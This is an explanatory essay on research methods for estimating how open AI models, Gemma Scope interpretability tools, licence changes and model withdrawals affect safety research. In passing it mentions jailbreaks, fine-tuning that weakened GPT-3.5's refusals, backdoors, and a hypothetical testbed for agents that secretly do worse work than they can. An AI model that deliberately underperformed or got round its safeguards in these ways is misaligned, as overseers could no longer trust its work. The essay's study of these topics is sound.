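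An event study that estimates a separate effect for each year since opening recovers the 1 and the 4 here, but only because both collections respond in the same way. If opening instead added 1 paper every year to A and 4 to B, the event study would give an effect of 1 in the first year and −2 in the second, because it wrongly assumes that A's first-year effect also applies to B.

This matters less in practice when many units never gain access. Abadie and colleagues think it rarely ruins a real study. In their analysis of US divorce laws, an ordinary regression gives a change of −0.22 divorces per 1,000 people, and the average of the year-by-year effects is −0.28. Many states in their data never changed their law, so the regression had plenty of valid controls.

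In the main cell-line comparison, half of the papers were controls whose materials never entered the repository. The check that uses only deposited papers is more vulnerable because it relies partly on papers whose materials entered earlier as controls for those whose materials entered later, and the estimated effect kept growing for ten years. Its estimates of 58 to 63 percent could therefore be too low.

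The newer methods need correct dates. *Staggered Adoption DiD Designs with Misclassification and Anticipation* (2025) points out that misrecorded timing can bring forbidden comparisons back. If a collection opened in 2002 but a database gives 2003, the method will use it as an unopened control for 2002, when people were already ordering from it. These methods also don't solve the problem with flagged papers. Renault and colleagues got similar false rises with them.

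### Many papers but few events

Furman and Stern's 108 deposited papers came from only three collections, and only two agreements eased access to the DuPont mice covered in the 130 papers. Papers exposed to the same event were also exposed to whatever else happened to that collection or technology at the time.

Suppose each paper's yearly citations vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10, and shocks that move all the papers in a collection together have a standard deviation of 2. With two collections, and ignoring noise in the control group, the standard error of the average change depends on the number of papers as follows.

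| Papers in the two collections | Standard error if papers were independent | True standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 1.4 |

Adding papers averages out the luck of individual papers but not the two common shocks. With 10,000 papers, treating them as independent makes the estimate look about 14 times as precise as it is.

The usual remedy is to cluster the standard errors by event. This allows for correlation among all papers from one collection and estimates uncertainty from the differences between collections. Clustering by individual paper, which is more common, allows only for correlation in a paper's own citations from year to year.

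Clustering by event needs a reasonable number of events. Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025), in *Inference with few treated units*, simulated studies with 100 control units and no true effect, using standard errors that are reliable in large samples. A test that should have given false positives 5 percent of the time gave many more:

| Treated units | False positives |
|---|---|
| 1 | 84% |
| 2 | 35% |
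| 3 | 22% |
| 4 | 16% |
| 5 | 15% |

With one treated unit, the regression fits that unit exactly. This leaves no residual for estimating how much the unit would have varied by chance, so the formula sets that variation to zero. Each treated unit here is a whole event, so three transferred collections count as three units however many papers they contain. A larger control group does not help, and *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022) warns that adding control clusters while the number of treated ones stays small can increase false positives.

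The same problem can affect part of an event study. In the divorce data, South Dakota changed its law eight years after the previous state did, so the eight earliest pre-change estimates come from South Dakota alone. The clustered standard errors do not reflect how imprecise those estimates are. Similarly, the ten-year effect of depositing cell lines rests almost entirely on the Salk and Sloan-Kettering transfers of 1981, because the data end seven years after Gazdar's collection moved.

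### Borrowing uncertainty from controls and earlier years

When economists have too few events to tell how much results vary by chance, they can estimate that variation from collections where nothing happened. Suppose citations to one collection rise by 30 percent after it opens, while citations to 24 similar collections that did not open all change by less than 30 percent in either direction. If opening had no effect, the opened collection would have a 1 in 25 chance of showing the largest change, so the p-value is 0.04. Alvarez and colleagues describe a similar method by Conley and Taber, and *Extensions for Inference in Difference-in-Differences with Few Treated Clusters* (2023) adapts it to events with different dates.

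With a single event, this test needs about 20 control groups to reach significance at the 5 percent level. DuPont's agreements left only two other types of mouse for comparison, so if the test treated each type as one unit, the p-value for either agreement could not be lower than 1/3.

The test also assumes that the opened collection varies as much by chance as the others do. Gazdar's collection contributed six papers and the Salk collection 72, so an average over Gazdar's papers would vary far more. Economists can rescale for size but cannot easily correct for differences they do not observe.

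The economist can also use placebo dates. She pretends that access changed in an earlier year and estimates the effect using only data from before the real change. Repeating this for many years shows how large an "effect" ordinary fluctuations can produce. If twelve placebo dates give estimates between −6 and 8 percent and the true date gives 30 percent, chance is an unlikely explanation.

Placebo dates require a long record in which the earlier years were about as volatile as the later ones. The average tumour paper came out only about four years before its deposit, which allows very few placebo dates. Estimates for neighbouring years also share most of their data, so twelve dates provide much less than twelve independent tests. A placebo date also can't rule out that the effect came from something else that happened in the same year as the real change, such as the closure of a rival repository.

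More events are the best protection against such coincidences. Baruffaldi and Gaessler's 102 accidents and disasters struck different institutions in different years, so they are unlikely to share another cause. Guarding against displacement makes it harder to find that many events, because a study has to compare whole fields to catch papers that move between datasets. Ten fields with 200 datasets each provide only ten units to compare.

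## What has been measured about open AI models and research

The evidence on open AI models comes from even fewer events. The nearest thing to a natural experiment is in Habibi (2025), *Open Sourcing GPTs*, a paper mainly about why companies give advanced models away. One part of the paper compares language-model researchers with other machine-learning researchers before and after a single release, Meta's LLaMA in February 2023. The language-model researchers' activity on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, rose by an estimated 40 to 140 percent. All figures from the study come from its January 2025 version.

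### Researchers' code before and after LLaMA

Habibi started with Papers with Code, a site that linked machine-learning papers to their code, and selected more than 108,000 papers from 2019 onwards with official code on GitHub. GitHub lists each project's contributors, so Habibi could identify the people who worked on the code for these papers. To find the papers about language models, Habibi had two existing models label 20,000 other papers, then used the labels to train a smaller model that classified the main sample by title and abstract.

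The comparison covers about 6,400 language-model researchers and 4,800 others. GitHub contributions have some advantages over citations as an outcome measure, because they appear within days and include projects that never lead to a paper. Because the comparison follows people, a switch from one model to another also doesn't automatically count as a gain.

On papers kept back for testing, the sorting model scored 0.78 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed papers and false matches. Random mistakes of this kind mix the two groups, which usually makes an estimate too low.

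The dates of the papers could cause a larger error in the other direction. Habibi collected the data in January 2024 and does not say that a researcher's language-model papers had to predate LLaMA. If they did not, a researcher could be counted as treated because of a paper from autumn 2023, and writing that paper would itself have caused a burst of activity after the release.

In an invented example, LLaMA has no effect. Researchers with an older paper make 10 contributions a week throughout, while those with a paper from late 2023 go from 5 a week to 15 as they write it. Language-model research was growing quickly, so half of its researchers have a late-2023 paper, compared with a fifth of other researchers.

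| Contributions a week | Before | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model researchers | 7.5 | 12.5 | 1.67 |
| Other researchers | 9 | 11 | 1.22 |

Dividing 1.67 by 1.22 gives an apparent effect of 36 percent, close to the bottom of the study's range. Defining both groups by papers from before 2023 would remove the error. Dating the adoption of a writing tool by the first paper that shows signs of it causes a similar error.

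### Five events in eight months

Access to LLaMA also changed in several steps. According to the encyclopedia article *Llama (language model)*, Meta announced the model on 24 February 2023 and gave the weights case by case to researchers who applied. Someone leaked them about a week later. Llama 2, which OpenUK's *AI Openness* (2026) dates to 18 July 2023, had a licence that allowed most commercial use.

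| Date | Event | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT | Anyone could prompt a capable model |
| 24 February 2023 | LLaMA | Approved researchers could get the weights |
| Early March 2023 | Leak | Anyone could get the weights, without permission |
| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 | Customers could prompt a much stronger model |
| 18 July 2023 | Llama 2 | Anyone could get a newer model, with permission |

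The leak made the model easier to get but didn't change the legal restrictions on using it, much as scientists once shared DuPont's mice with each other against their universities' rules. Llama 2 eased the legal restrictions, but it was also a better model, whereas the cancer mice were the same before and after DuPont's agreement. An estimate that uses February as its starting date can't separate the effects of easier access, looser legal restrictions and a better model.

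The timing of LLaMA's release was also related to the promise of the field. ChatGPT had appeared twelve weeks earlier, and money, students and attention were moving into language models regardless of what Meta did. Computer vision researchers had no comparable boom, so they are a poor guide to what language-model researchers would have done without LLaMA. An event study can't correct for this, because twelve weeks is too short to learn how the boom alone was changing the two groups. Habibi also includes a check on GPT-4, but weekly data leave only two full weeks in which LLaMA was out and GPT-4 was not.

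The weekly estimates also dip in the week of the release, when hardly anyone could have built on the model yet, so something other than its use seems to affect them. Conference deadlines could be one cause, since programmers are busiest just before a deadline and vision and language conferences have deadlines in different weeks.

The number of contributions is an imperfect measure of research, because a corrected typo and a new training method can each count as one contribution. In spring 2023, many programmers were adapting LLaMA to run on ordinary laptops, which was useful but mostly engineering. Some researchers may also have moved from private code to public projects, which would make more of their work visible without increasing the amount they did.

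The release could also have affected the comparison group. If a vision researcher took up LLaMA, her extra activity would raise the comparison group's total and make the estimate too low. If she dropped a vision project to do so, her total might not change, and the study would miss the shift away from vision research. The study follows thousands of people, but they all experienced the same release in the same months, so the effective number of treated units is one.

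The study is good evidence that language-model researchers became more active in 2023 relative to their colleagues. It is still unclear how much of that change LLaMA caused, and the estimate doesn't separate safety research from other work.

*Position* (2025), which proposes requiring leading AI companies to release small open versions of their models, also calls the LLaMA release a natural experiment. Its evidence is that more than 60 peer-reviewed studies used models derived from LLaMA for safety work, such as defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). This count doesn't show how many of the studies needed LLaMA.

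Keenable's *Llama remains research's dominant open model* (2026) counts how often the titles and abstracts of 277,735 AI preprints mention each model. Llama's share peaked at 2.66 percent in late 2024 and had fallen to 1.92 percent by summer 2026, while the share for Qwen, a Chinese family of open models, rose from almost nothing to 1.30 percent. Some researchers probably switched from Llama to Qwen.

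### Research that needs the weights

Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) read papers to see what researchers did with open models. Their study, *The Use of Open Models in Research*, was done for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. They chose eight families of open models, including GPT-2, Llama 2 and Mistral, and for each family reviewed up to 100 of the most-cited papers that named it in the title or abstract. In 258 cases, covering 242 different papers, the research required access to the model's weights.

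| Use | Share of the 258 | Possible without weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning (training a model further for a particular task) | 67% | To a limited extent |
| Examining a model's internal workings | 27% | To a limited extent |
| Compressing a model so that it needs less computing | 27% | No |
| Other modifications | 16% | No |
| Continued pretraining (further training on a large body of general text) | 8% | No |
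| Combining models | 8% | No |
| Testing models on different hardware | 1% | No |
| Prompting | Not counted | Yes |

Miller and colleagues also reviewed about 200 papers that named closed models. Of these, 129 used GPT-4 or Claude 3, and all 129 prompted the models. A separate search found eight papers that fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 through OpenAI's interface.

Several of the examples are safety research. A team in Singapore located layers inside Llama 2 and Mistral that were critical to safety, then edited them to make the models resist jailbreaks, which they could not have done by prompting. Closed models were also useful. One of the eight fine-tuning papers showed that a handful of harmful training examples weakened GPT-3.5's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. The researchers needed a capable model with working safeguards, and the limited interface gave them enough access for the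 experiment.

The samples differ partly because of how CSET built them. The reviewers excluded papers that only prompted an open model, because prompting doesn't require the weights. The table shows that each of these uses occurs in published work, but because of this exclusion it can't show what share of research on open models requires weights.

Counting the papers that need model weights can't show how much research the weights cause, because the effect of any one release depends on what else researchers could have used. Suppose 100 papers fine-tune Llama 2. Without it, 70 of the teams would have fine-tuned Mistral, 20 would have prompted GPT-4 to answer a narrower question, and 10 would have written nothing. All 100 papers needed weights, but the release of Llama 2 added only 10 papers and changed the subject of 20. If no company had released weights, none of the 100 papers could have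 been written in its present form, and many of the teams would have found other topics.

The line between the two kinds of access also moves. During the project, OpenAI halved the amount of data that a customer could upload for fine-tuning. It also began to offer direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Miller and colleagues still class that technique as needing weights, because the papers they read predate the change. A company could also let outsiders inspect a closed model's internal workings, although Miller and colleagues note that this would risk exposing its intellectual property.

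Universities took part in 87 percent of the papers and companies in half. This fits the idea that open models help people who can't afford to build their own, but CSET cautions that universities may dominate mainly because they publish more of their work.

### Whether anyone can trust and repeat the findings

Openness could improve research without increasing the number of papers. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) argues that using closed models undermines many of the conclusions researchers draw from them.

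A closed model can change or disappear. Between March and June 2023, the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a test of recognising prime numbers changed by as much as 60 percent. The versions of GPT-3.5 in that comparison are no longer available, so nobody can repeat the experiment. Someone who downloads a model's weights can keep them and rerun the same version years later.

A closed product may also contain much more than a language model. It may add hidden instructions to the user's question, search the web, pass sums to a calculator or filter the answer. If the product refuses a dangerous request, an outsider can't tell whether training made the model refuse or a separate filter blocked its reply. This matters for safety research because a method that improves the filter may not improve the model.

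Closed products also give researchers too little information. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, but most products show only the words selected. Michaelov and colleagues give the example of a camper who forgets her pillow and fills an old sweater with something instead. To test whether a model understands the situation, a researcher would compare the probabilities it gives to "leaves", which would work, and "water", which would not. The model's most probable word reveals little about either probability.

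| What the researcher wants to do | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Show that a behaviour can occur | Enough | Enough |
| Measure or compare how models behave | Enough only if the developer fixes the problems above | Enough |
| Explain behaviour from a model's internal workings | Not enough | Sometimes enough |

The last entry is "sometimes" because a model's weights don't show what data it was trained on. A team that wants to trace an unwanted behavior to its source may also need the training data and copies of the model saved during training. A few models, including OLMo and Pythia, were released with both.

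Michaelov and colleagues argue about which inferences are valid, but they don't measure how many published findings on closed models are wrong, so the size of the benefit from using open models is unknown. Their advice to use an open-weight model wherever possible also has a drawback for safety research, which often concerns the most capable systems or products that millions of people use. A reliable result about a small open model may not hold for a larger closed one. They accept that closed products are the right subject for studying harm to users of those products, and that a single demonstration of dangerous behaviour can be important even if nobody can reproduce it later.

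Displacement can be useful even when it doesn't increase the number of papers. If a laboratory moves an experiment from a closed model to an open one, other teams can check the result.

### Funding, computing and sudden loss of access

Newer studies are larger but mostly report associations. *Open Science, Closed Models* (Trišović and Sivaloganathan, 2026) linked the funding of 104,226 scientific papers to their use of 590 AI models. Papers that acknowledged cloud credits from companies were less likely to involve open-weight models, while those that acknowledged donated hardware or time on supercomputers were more likely to. The credits may steer researchers towards closed models, but laboratories that already want to use GPT-4 also have good reason to apply for OpenAI's credits, so the paper describes its results as associations.

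Citation counts overstate how many papers use an AI model. The study used a language model to read the sentences in which each paper cited an AI model, and estimated that 64 percent of the papers only mentioned the model, 20 percent used it unchanged, and 16 percent modified it or built on it.

Studies of computing power have the same limits. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, reviewed 6,517 papers and surveyed 229 lead authors, and found that papers that used more computing power received more citations. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) examined papers at leading language-processing conferences and reached the more cautious conclusion stated in its title. Successful groups attract both computers and citations, so neither result shows what a grant of computing time would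 do for a group that lacks it. There seems to be no causal evidence on such grants.

*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) comes closer to a natural experiment. It measures how often programmers copied public code projects in the weeks around four US policy events, including the October 2022 restrictions on chip exports, and compares language-model projects with all others. However, chip controls limit computing power rather than access to models, and the comparison has the same weakness as the LLaMA study. ChatGPT appeared less than eight weeks after the October controls, so measurements over a longer period would include ChatGPT's effect on language-model projects.

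Some of the best-identified evidence comes from people who lost access to a language model. *Beyond Code* (2025) studies software developers whose access ended suddenly. A sudden cut-off affects everyone at once, including people who would never have chosen to stop, which removes much of the selection effect. The paper also describes an earlier study by Kreitmeir and Raschky of Italian developers who lost ChatGPT. The developers' output did not change significantly overall in the short period studied, and less experienced developers did better. These results are about writing software with a closed product. A safety researcher who loses the weights she is studying loses the subject of her experiment, and may not be able to replace it quickly.

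### What counts as safety research

None of these studies estimates an effect on safety research, and a study that tried would first need to define safety research. Existing counts use very different definitions. *The state of global AI safety research*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at CSET, includes work on algorithmic fairness and explainable machine learning. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) separates safety from ethics, using keyword lists and a language model that discards irrelevant papers. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* considers only papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS.

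| Source | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| ETO | Safety-related articles, 2017–2022 | About 30,000 |
| *Mind the Gap!* | Papers matching safety keywords and no ethics keywords | 2,874 of 6,442 safety and ethics papers |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | Safety papers at the three conferences, 2025 | 744 of 12,249 (6.1%) |
| The same | Safety papers at ICLR and ICML, 2026 | 999 of 11,979 (8.3%) |

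Counts of safety research depend on both the definition used and the range of publications covered. ETO's *AI safety* page lists 646 articles from 2019 to 2024 with an author at Carnegie Mellon University, while the conference count includes only 585 safety papers worldwide for those years. Similar totals may also cover different research. ETO's *Who cares about trust?* reports 29,858 articles on "trustworthy AI" over five years, almost the same as its total for safety, but explains that the two categories only partly overlap.

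A study of open models would ideally find similar effects under narrow and broad definitions of safety research. If a release increases research on fairness but not on detecting deception, a funder needs to know that, and a single total would not show it.

### Sorting papers without creating a trend

Searching for papers by keyword alone produces false matches. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026), a study of language-model safety tests, had to exclude papers on "iOS jailbreak", which is about unlocking iPhones. Text searches can also confuse papers that study a resource with papers that use it. *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (2025) therefore looks for mentions of supercomputers in the acknowledgments, where authors thank the facilities they used. The same approach could identify papers that relied on a grant of computing time.

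When a subject is rare, even a small error rate can badly distort a count of its papers. Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 machine-learning papers are about safety, and a program finds 90 percent of them but wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It flags 1,800 safety papers and 980 others, so 35 percent of its list is wrong. If the number of safety papers then grows by 20 percent and the number of other papers stays the same, the list grows by only 13 percent.

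The program could also report growth in safety research that never happened. After a popular open model appears, words such as "alignment" and "jailbreak" may spread into papers on other subjects. If the share of those papers that the program wrongly flags rises from 1 to 1.5 percent, the list grows by 18 percent even if the amount of safety research stays the same. To catch this, people would have to check samples of papers from before and after the release, ideally without seeing the date or the name of the model.

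The mix of topics has also changed. *Whose Safety?* (2026) finds that work on interpreting and understanding models fell from 56 percent of safety papers in 2020 to 33 percent in 2025. Research on attacks, defences and limits on what models can do rose from 18 to 60 percent. Agent foundations, a theoretical field concerned with how ideal agents would reason, fell from 18 to less than 1 percent. The 2020 figures may rest on very few papers (19 and 6 out of 34 would give exactly the reported shares for interpretability and agent foundations). A topic's share can also fall while its number of papers grows. Still, a program trained on safety papers from 2020 would probably miss much of today's safety research.

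### Work outside the journals and conferences

Counts of conference papers leave out preprints, workshop papers, technical reports and blog posts. This is a large omission in alignment research, because many researchers post their results on the Alignment Forum, a discussion website. A reply under *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* cites an analysis in which forum posts and preprints together rose from fewer than 20 in 2017 to more than 400 in 2022. Forum posts grew much faster than preprints, so a count of preprints alone would have understated the growth.

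Counting every format creates the opposite problem, since one project may appear as a forum post, a preprint and a conference paper. To count projects, an economist has to link these versions and date each project from the earliest. Preprint servers can also list one paper under several subjects, and *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) distinguishes such listings from unique papers. AI writing tools may also be raising the number of papers in every field. This would affect safety's share of all papers less than the number of safety papers, provided the tools help safety researchers about as much as others.

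Some safety research is never published. AI companies test and monitor their own models, and they may keep the results secret for commercial or security reasons. If an open release lets outsiders rediscover and publish what a company already knew, the amount of published research grows by more than total knowledge does. The public may still benefit, because other developers can use the finding. A company that stops publishing its safety research will seem to have stopped doing it.

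Counting people avoids some of these problems. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people work full-time on technical AI safety and 500 on non-technical work, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. But according to *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, most of the growth in conference papers comes from outside dedicated safety organisations. A count of full-time staff would miss a university group that publishes one safety paper a year, and open models may help such groups in particular.

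### Capability work and quality

Authors can describe a paper as safety research when it mainly makes models more useful. One study in CSET's sample found a simpler way to train models on human preferences. This is alignment research in the usual sense, since it makes a model behave more as people want, but the study's authors also claimed that one of the resulting models was the strongest of its size. Someone who counts this paper as safety research should count similar papers from before the release the same way. Otherwise, a change in how authors describe their work will look like a change in the research itself.

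One solution is to record separately whether each paper is safety research and whether its main result is better general performance. The preference-training paper would meet both criteria. An economist could then report the effect on all safety papers and on those whose main result is not better general performance.

Quality is harder to judge. Papers on popular topics and well-known models tend to get more citations, and a release can make a model popular regardless of what researchers learn from it. Acceptance at a leading conference is a rough filter, and the three conferences kept accepting 20 to 30 percent of submissions while the number of safety papers grew. But reviewers there mostly assess whether a paper is new and technically sound, while a funder may care more about whether a detection method still works on a different model, or whether a developer adopted it. Experts could rate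 a random sample of papers on such questions without knowing which model each team had used. They could also test a detection method on a model its authors had never seen.

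## Past events that could reveal effects on AI safety research

Companies have released, relicensed and withdrawn AI models many times, and software maintainers have moved dozens of published evaluations into shared libraries. Some of these events changed access to certain models or evaluations but not others, so they might reveal effects on safety research that no study has yet estimated.

### A general release and the topics that need weights

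Almost anyone who wanted Meta's LLaMA could get it within about a week of its release in February 2023, so the natural choice is an exposure design like the one Hill and Stein used for proteins. The treated group would be safety topics that need a model's weights, such as finding the components that make a model refuse a request. The controls would be safety topics that need only prompting, such as testing whether rewording a request gets past the refusal.

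*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes three levels of access that could help sort research topics. Black-box access lets outsiders query a model and read its answers. Grey-box access adds limited information about the model's internals, such as the probabilities of possible next words, and white-box access lets outsiders see all the internal calculations. LLaMA should have helped white-box topics the most. The boundary is blurry because some work can be done with less access, but only badly. For instance, black-box methods have proved unreliable for detecting backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour.

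An economist could start from CSET's list of uses that require model weights, but would have to sort topics using papers from before LLaMA's release. Otherwise, a topic could end up in the treated group because its researchers adopted LLaMA.

Making the same split outside safety research gives a triple difference. In an invented example, the numbers of papers change as follows.

| Papers a year | Before | After | Ratio |
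|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, needs weights | 100 | 300 | 3.0 |
| Safety, prompting only | 200 | 400 | 2.0 |
| Other subjects, need weights | 1,000 | 2,400 | 2.4 |
| Other subjects, prompting only | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2.0 |

Within safety, work that needs weights grew 1.5 times as much as prompting work. Outside safety, it grew 1.2 times as much. Dividing 1.5 by 1.2 gives a triple difference of 1.25. LLaMA also helped people outside safety who needed weights, and the division removes any gain the two fields shared, so the result doesn't mean that LLaMA raised safety research by 25 percent. If LLaMA had raised weight-based work by 50 percent in both fields, the triple difference would be 1, the same as if it had no effect.

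The other subjects still help set limits on the estimate of LLaMA's effect. Cheaper graphics chips or better training methods might have favoured weight-based work in every subject. If these other causes explain none of the 20 percent gap outside safety, LLaMA's effect on weight-based safety research is 50 percent, and if they explain all of it, the effect is 25 percent. This assumes that they helped safety and non-safety work equally.

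Using the prompting topics as controls is the weakest part of the design. LLaMA came out between ChatGPT and GPT-4, so people who worked by prompting also had far better models to study. Their topics would have grown quickly even without LLaMA, which would make its effect look too small. If researchers dropped prompting projects to work on LLaMA, that would make the effect look too large. The data could show that safety research shifted towards topics that need weights, but they are weak evidence of how much research the release added.

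### Interpretability tools for some models and not others

Many interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside models, use sparse autoencoders. These smaller networks break a model's internal activity into features that people can often recognise, such as one that responds to fraudulent emails. Training a full set of autoencoders is expensive, so few university groups can make their own.

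Google DeepMind (2024) released hundreds of these tools on 31 July 2024 under the name Gemma Scope, covering the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of its open-weight model Gemma 2. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) announced a larger set, covering every size of Gemma 3, on 19 December. Producing it required storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters in total.

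Google DeepMind presumably chose Gemma because it was the company's own model, not because interpretability work on Gemma was about to grow quickly. If so, the choice resembles an administrative accident more than a curator's selection of promising cell lines. The company credits the first release with enabling research on hallucinations, on finding secrets hidden in a model and on training safer models, but does not say what researchers would have done without the tools.

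According to Wikipedia's *Gemma (language model)*, Gemma 2 came out on 27 June 2024, 34 days before its tools were released. Hardly anyone could have finished a paper on it in that time, so there is no useful "before" period. Gemma 3 came out on 12 March 2025, just over nine months before the second release. That is short, but machine-learning researchers often post results within months of starting, so an economist could count papers month by month.

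The best comparison would use both the model and the subject of each paper. Sparse autoencoders help with interpretability but do little for someone fine-tuning Gemma 3 to translate legal documents, so the number of other papers on Gemma 3 measures the model's general popularity. Suppose interpretability papers on Gemma 3 rose from 10 to 18 a month and other papers on it rose from 40 to 48. The growth factors are 1.8 and 1.2, and their ratio is 1.5. If both kinds of paper grew by the same factor on other open models of similar size, the estimated effect of the tools is a 50 percent increase in interpretability papers on Gemma 3.

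The whole increase could come from researchers switching models. At the general growth rate of 1.2, there would have been 12 interpretability papers on Gemma 3 instead of 18, and the teams behind the six extra papers might otherwise have studied a different model. The other models would then have lost six papers, and using them as controls would push the estimate above 50 percent. An economist could partly check this by following everyone who had published interpretability work before December 2025 and counting their papers on any model. But nearly all of these researchers could use the new tools, so there is no obvious control group for their total output.

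The timing of the releases also makes the effect hard to measure. After the first Gemma Scope, some researchers probably expected tools for Gemma 3 and waited for them, which would lower the "before" figure. Gemma 4 then arrived 15 weeks after Gemma Scope 2, before many projects using the tools could have appeared. By that time, the Google DeepMind team had deprioritized fundamental research on sparse autoencoders, so a small effect might reflect fading interest in the method rather than the value of publishing tools.

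The event could still provide usable evidence on whether free tools attract interpretability research to a model, but it provides much less evidence on whether they increase the total amount of that research.

### A new licence that came with a new model

In *Gemma 4* (2026), Google announced on 2 April that the new model would be the first in its family under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. If Google had put the existing Gemma models under the same licence, only the legal terms would have changed, much as in the Onco mouse agreement.

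The licence change that came with Gemma 4 apparently did not extend to older Gemma models. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, last modified the day before the launch, still govern the Gemma models listed in an appendix and refer users of Gemma 4 to a separate licence. Gemma 4 is also a better model, and Google calls it its most intelligent open model to date. A rise in research on Gemma 4 could therefore come from the licence, the model's abilities or the launch publicity, since all three changed on the same day.

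The older terms contain restrictions that might worry a university lawyer. Anyone who shares a modified model must pass on Google's restrictions. Google may restrict use that it reasonably believes breaks the rules, and if it terminates a user's agreement, the user must delete all copies. Google's *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* contains the term most relevant to safety research, a ban on attempts to "override or circumvent safety filters". Read literally, this could cover an academic who tests jailbreaks.

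The term probably deterred few safety researchers. When Google announced Gemma Scope 2, it invited them to study jailbreaks on Gemma 3, which was not under the Apache licence. Developers had also downloaded Gemma models more than 400 million times and made over 100,000 variants before the licence changed. This evidence doesn't rule out some deterrence, especially among cautious institutions, but it suggests that a study would be looking for a small effect.

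An economist could compare the share of jailbreak papers among papers on Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, then make the same comparison between successive generations of a model whose licence stayed the same. If Gemma 3's licence terms had deterred jailbreak research, the share should be higher for Gemma 4. But a more capable model with different safeguards could attract more jailbreak research under any licence. Even perfect data would not solve this problem, which is the main reason the licence change is weak evidence.

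### Withdrawals of hosted models

Codex was an OpenAI model for writing computer code, available only through the company's interface. On Monday 20 March 2023, OpenAI announced that it would end support that Thursday. *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models*, published by AI Snake Oil, counted about a hundred academic papers that had used Codex and warned that nobody would be able to reproduce them. Three days' notice left researchers little time to prepare, so the shutdown at first seems to be a sudden loss, like a laboratory fire. An economist could compare the later output of researchers who relied on Codex with that of researchers who used other hosted models.

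But many researchers still had access to Codex after 23 March 2023, the date OpenAI had planned to end it. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* reports that OpenAI promised to keep supporting it for researchers. OpenAI's status notice *Outage on code-davinci-002* (2023) records a 15-minute failure of the main Codex model on 2 June, so the model was still running ten weeks after its planned end. A study that used 23 March as the date of the loss would wrongly treat these researchers as cut off.

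The reasons for the withdrawal also make its effects harder to measure. Companies tend to retire models when they have better ones, and OpenAI had released GPT-4 six days before the announcement, so interest in Codex would probably have fallen anyway. This is a selection effect in reverse, since companies withdraw a resource just as it becomes less valuable. Willison (2023), in *OpenAI to discontinue support for the Codex API*, adds that the model had been free for more than a year and that people used it for many purposes besides code, so probably few of its users worked on safety.

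The announcement may still have changed behaviour. Willison thought the short notice was shaking people's confidence in OpenAI as a platform to build on. Researchers who used Codex might have moved to open-weight models sooner than users of other companies' hosted models did. Comparing the two groups would be a useful way to measure the effect of the threat of losing access, but not the effect of actually losing it.

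Google's removal of Gemma from AI Studio, its site for developers, is better suited to a natural experiment because the cause had nothing to do with how promising the model was for research. TechRadar's *Google shutters developer-only Gemma AI model* reports that Google removed it after Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that it had invented a story of sexual misconduct about her. However, developers could still reach Gemma through Google's programming interface, and anyone who had downloaded the weights still had them. The researchers most likely to depend on Gemma lost almost nothing, so the removal can reveal little about how access to the model affects their work.

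### Why testbeds lack an earlier period

A testbed often appears at the same time as the question it studies. Suppose a team publishes a set of tasks for catching AI agents that secretly do worse work than they can. No earlier paper studied exactly that behaviour, and 40 appear over the next two years. The testbed may have made those papers possible, or newer models may have begun to show the behaviour, prompting one team to build the testbed and others to write papers. The count rises from 0 to 40 either way, and no event study can tell which explanation is right because the count is zero in every earlier year.

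Safety benchmarks also have little history. *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, which examined 31 benchmarks on jailbreaks, prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a model reads) and hallucination, observes that the field emerged almost entirely after November 2022.

Counting papers on a broader subject, such as deception in AI, would provide data from before a particular testbed existed. But one testbed might account for so little of the research on a large subject that its effect would be undetectable amid ordinary variation. Comparing questions that have testbeds with questions that don't is no more reliable, because people build testbeds for questions they expect to matter, and without earlier data an economist can't check whether the two groups were already diverging.

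Selection among testbeds also seems strong. In the same sample, a benchmark paper's citation count correlated at 0.73 with its most prominent author's h-index, a measure of how many well-cited papers someone has written. Famous authors may make better benchmarks, attract more attention, or both.

A usable design therefore needs a testbed that, like the cell lines, already had a record of use before it became easier to obtain.

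### Published evaluations in a maintained library

Many evaluations first appear as a paper with a folder of research code and are later added to a library. The largest such library is Inspect Evals, which the UK AI Security Institute created with the Vector Institute and Arcadia Impact, its manager. Arcadia Impact dates the official launch to November 2024, while Inspect Evals' *About the Register* traces the project to a collection of examples from May of that year. The library now hosts more than 120 evaluations, including AgentHarm, which tests whether AI agents will carry out harmful requests.

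Porting an evaluation means rewriting it to run in a common software framework. Allaire explains in *Announcing Inspect Evals* that organisations had been keeping their own versions of evaluations, which duplicated work and meant the versions weren't reviewed by outsiders. Agent evaluations were particularly slow to set up, and the Inspect Evals library lets people run them on any model with a single command.

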